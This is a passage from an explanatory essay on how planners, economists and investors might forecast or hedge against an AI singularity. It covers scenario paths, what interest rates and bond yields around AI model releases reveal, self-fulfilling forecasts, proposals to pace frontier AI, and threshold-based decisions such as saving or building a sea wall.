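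The range is usually wider for more distant dates, because a singularity has more time to happen. It also depends on how fast the aftermath unfolds. If a singularity happened in November 2050, most of the city's residents would probably still live there at the end of the year, unless it had killed them.

### Conditions, scenarios and silence

The planner could publish her 80% as a forecast conditional on no singularity by 2050. That would be honest, but readers still wouldn't know how likely the condition is. She would also have to consider why no singularity had happened. AI research might have got harder, but there might also have been a war over Taiwan or a worldwide ban on AI, and either of those could affect a port. A forecast conditional on no singularity is therefore not quite the same as one that ignores AI.

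Another option is to describe several futures. Two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did this in June 2025. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, charted US output per person since 1870 and drew four paths to 2050:

- Output per person keeps growing at its historical rate of about 1.9% a year.
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade.
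- A benign singularity lets machines produce everything, which ends scarcity.
- Machines become malevolent and humans die out.

The second path ends only a few thousand dollars above the first, because an extra 0.3 points a year for ten years adds up to about 3%. Wynne and Derr called the two singularity paths hypothetical and saw little evidence for giving either much weight. They wrote this more than a year before METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

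They didn't say whether "little weight" meant 1% or 10%, and for some purposes even 1% is a lot. If a benign singularity would make people a thousand times richer, a 1% chance of one would make average expected income eleven times as high as it would be without one, but would hardly change the median. An average of such different futures depends mostly on a guess about the most extreme one.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute modelled three scenarios up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. RAND simulated the economy up to 2045 in one world with AGI and another with only specialised AI tools, and warned readers not to treat either as a prediction.

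Official projections may also present a single path with no singularity. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron cite the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, in which US government debt rises from 100% of annual output to 172% by 2055. They calculate that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would limit the rise to about 124%. The baseline can't include explosive growth, whatever it assumes about ordinary AI. An economy growing by 30% a year becomes almost fourteen times as large in a decade, which would shrink a fixed debt from 172% of output to about 12%.

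A budget office has good reason to leave this out, since legislators need a common baseline for comparing bills. But anyone who treats the 172% as an unconditional forecast implicitly assigns zero probability to a singularity before 2055.

### Why bets are weak evidence

Bets are a poor guide to what people believe about a singularity, even though they are often a better guide to beliefs than what people say. Nobody could collect if a singularity killed everyone, and the winnings would hardly matter if it made everyone immensely rich.

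Suppose an investor gives a singularity by 2050 a 40% chance, and expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards. Somebody offers her a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Ignoring interest, the most she should pay is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = $0.06

Someone who saw only the price might conclude she thought a singularity was 6% likely. If she expected a singularity to cause extinction, she shouldn't pay anything, however likely she thought it was.

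The sceptic could instead pay the believer $100 now, and she would pay him back $200 in 2050 if there has been no singularity. He would have to trust her not to spend it all. This is a loan at about 3% a year, so if enough people expected a singularity, their expectation might show up in interest rates.

### How much should interest rates rise?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or to cause human extinction, because both expectations give people less reason to save.

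Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth could raise or lower their prices, because companies would earn more but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those earnings.

Chow and colleagues supported the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys covering 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. These data come from ordinary economies, so applying the result to 30% growth is a big extrapolation. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues had pointed out that rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

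How much rates should rise depends on how soon investors expect the event. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) use a model in which investments stop mattering after either "doom" or "bliss". If investors give this a probability *p* of happening before a bond repays them in *h* years, and nothing else changes, the yearly return they require is multiplied by

(1 − *p*)^(−1/*h*)

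With *p* at 40%, a lender has only a 60% chance of getting any use from the repayment, so she wants to be repaid 1.67 times as much. Over thirty years, that works out to only about 1.7% a year.

| Chance of doom or bliss before repayment | Rise in the 5-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 40% | 11 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 2.3 points |
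| 90% | 58 points | 8 points |

Interest rates are therefore much better evidence about a singularity in the next few years than about one in the next few decades. A fifteen-point rise in the five-year rate would be obvious, but a one-point rise in the thirty-year rate could mean that investors see a 26% chance of doom or bliss, or just that the government is borrowing more.

In March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin, one of the three economists behind the argument, called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said it was nothing like what he would expect if investors agreed with people in San Francisco about AI. He seems right about the next few years, but if the rate would otherwise have been 1%, a 40% chance of doom or bliss within thirty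 years would explain the whole difference.

The argument also depends on what growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make today's goods very cheap, but may have more if they expect it to produce an expensive treatment for ageing. People who fear extinction may plan for the futures in which they survive, as they do with other disasters.

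### What investors did when new AI came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested the argument by looking at US government bonds around the release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, yields, the returns bonds offer, should have risen. Instead, yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. In the economists' model, this drop means investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both.

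*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, an expanded version from July 2026, covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier, so investors apparently accepted lower interest in response to good news about AI progress.

Several economists have tried to explain this. Kung and Paron think faster growth would make government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while much of government spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion, and yields fall when bond prices rise.

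In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), used a different model and found that expecting AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. If two reasonable models predict opposite effects on rates, a change in rates can't by itself show which way investors' beliefs about AI have moved.

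The pattern may also depend on which releases economists count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases but rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, leaving roughly no effect overall. The two kinds use similar technology and had similar effects on the Metaculus date. Björkegren also noted that the original estimates implied that the 2023 and 2024 releases together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a surprisingly large drop when yields averaged around 4.25%.

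Estimates of the long-run real interest rate rose by about a point after 2020, and many people attributed part of the rise to AI. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) added up the changes in four such estimates during the three-day periods around AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those periods, so AI news didn't explain the rise. News about government budgets explained at most about a fifth of it. Investors may learn about AI gradually, between releases, which this method would miss.

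Commentators disagreed just as much about the bond market in 2026. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) noted that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November, and blamed high yields on government deficits. A Reuters columnist thought investors might finally be taking AI spending into account. According to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI* (2026), yields were climbing within a week of Brooks's article because people feared the Federal Reserve would raise rates to fight inflation.

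High prices for AI shares aren't clear evidence that a singularity is likely, either. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from an economist's outline, models a singularity that makes the economy 50% larger but cuts a typical household's consumption by 25%. Households buy AI shares as insurance because the shares do well when household consumption falls. In the model, a 1% chance of a singularity per period is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends.

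Bond yields seem to move around the time of AI releases, so investors are probably paying attention. But nobody can yet infer a date for the singularity from those movements, and in Andrews and Farboodi's model, no price could be used to distinguish a catastrophic outcome from an extremely good one.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described companies replacing white-collar workers with AI until consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell soon after it came out, though the timing doesn't prove that the essay caused the fall. If it did, a scenario that may never happen affected the economy two years before the date it was set. In the Mercatus Center interview, which discusses the episode, Halperin thought the essay's economics didn't add up, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy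 produces.

Forecasts can affect the arrival of AI in the same way. Suppose the chance of a singularity by 2035 would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and every ten points of published probability prompt enough caution to lower the chance by five points. A forecaster who publishes 60% then reduces the chance to 30%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 40%, because 60 − 40/2 = 40.

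If forecasts start a race instead, publishing a high figure makes it more accurate. Suppose the chance starts at 30% and rises five points for every ten published. The correct figure to publish is then 60%, because publishing it adds 30 points. Sometimes no figure is correct. If governments would ban the research as soon as the published chance exceeded 50%, every figure above 50% could turn out too high and every other figure too low.

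In Maresca's 2025 model, households that expect AI race to build up wealth before it arrives. He notes in a summary of the paper, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, that the extra investment would eventually raise consumption even if nobody invented the AI. A mistaken forecast can therefore make people richer, though they consume less in the meantime.

Forecasters can avoid the circularity by stating what they assume about the response. Lifland and colleagues did this in their forecast for 2027, which assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on track to make such an AI share human goals. They also warned that China could probably steal the method for training it. A reader more afraid of China than of AI might take the same date as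 a reason to develop AI faster.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a different conclusion from the acceleration. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

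He suggests, among other things, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This resembles the fixed delay in Li and colleagues' model, which rules out a blow-up but not enormous growth. The wait would give people time to check each system, but progress might still be fast.

Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. The same objection applies to dates, because when superhuman AI arrives depends partly on what Amodei and a few other people decide, and they can read the forecasts before deciding.

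They also have a stake in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that AI is advancing dangerously fast may also persuade investors that the company's product is very good. The warning may still be true, but this is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

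### What people can decide without a date

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if superhuman AI arrived before 2030. Paying for it makes sense if the chance of arrival before 2030 is above 5%, so someone who puts that chance at 10% should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 70%.

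People who need to prepare should also look at the early end of a forecast more than at its median. In August, the three AI Futures forecasters disagreed widely about the median date for the automated coder, but all gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Anyone who wanted to be 90% sure of being ready in time would have had nearly the same deadline under each forecast.

Some preparations are useful on almost any timeline. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Having these ready ten years early would waste some money and effort, but a year's delay could make an agreement impossible. Governments can also tie a rule to an event instead of a date, as Amodei's waiting period does. They would still have to define "much stronger", the same problem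 forecasters have with resolution criteria.

Saving for retirement involves a similar asymmetry. Someone who saves and then lives through a singularity has probably lost little, because the money would have been useless or unnecessary, while someone who spends everything and reaches old age in an ordinary world is poor. A 40% chance of a singularity may be a reason to save somewhat less, but not to stop saving.

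Other choices do depend on the date, such as whether to start ten years of medical training or build a power station that takes thirty years to pay for itself. The planner in the port city faces such a choice if she is considering a sea wall that would be useful mainly after 2050. If she can't tell whether the wall would do good or harm after a singularity, the possibility of one gives her no reason to build it or not to, which was Bostrom's objection to strong unpredictability. She can still weigh the wall's benefits in the other 60% of cases, where there is no singularity. She has to pay the full cost now, so she should build the wall if 60% of the benefits she would expect without a singularity would justify that cost.
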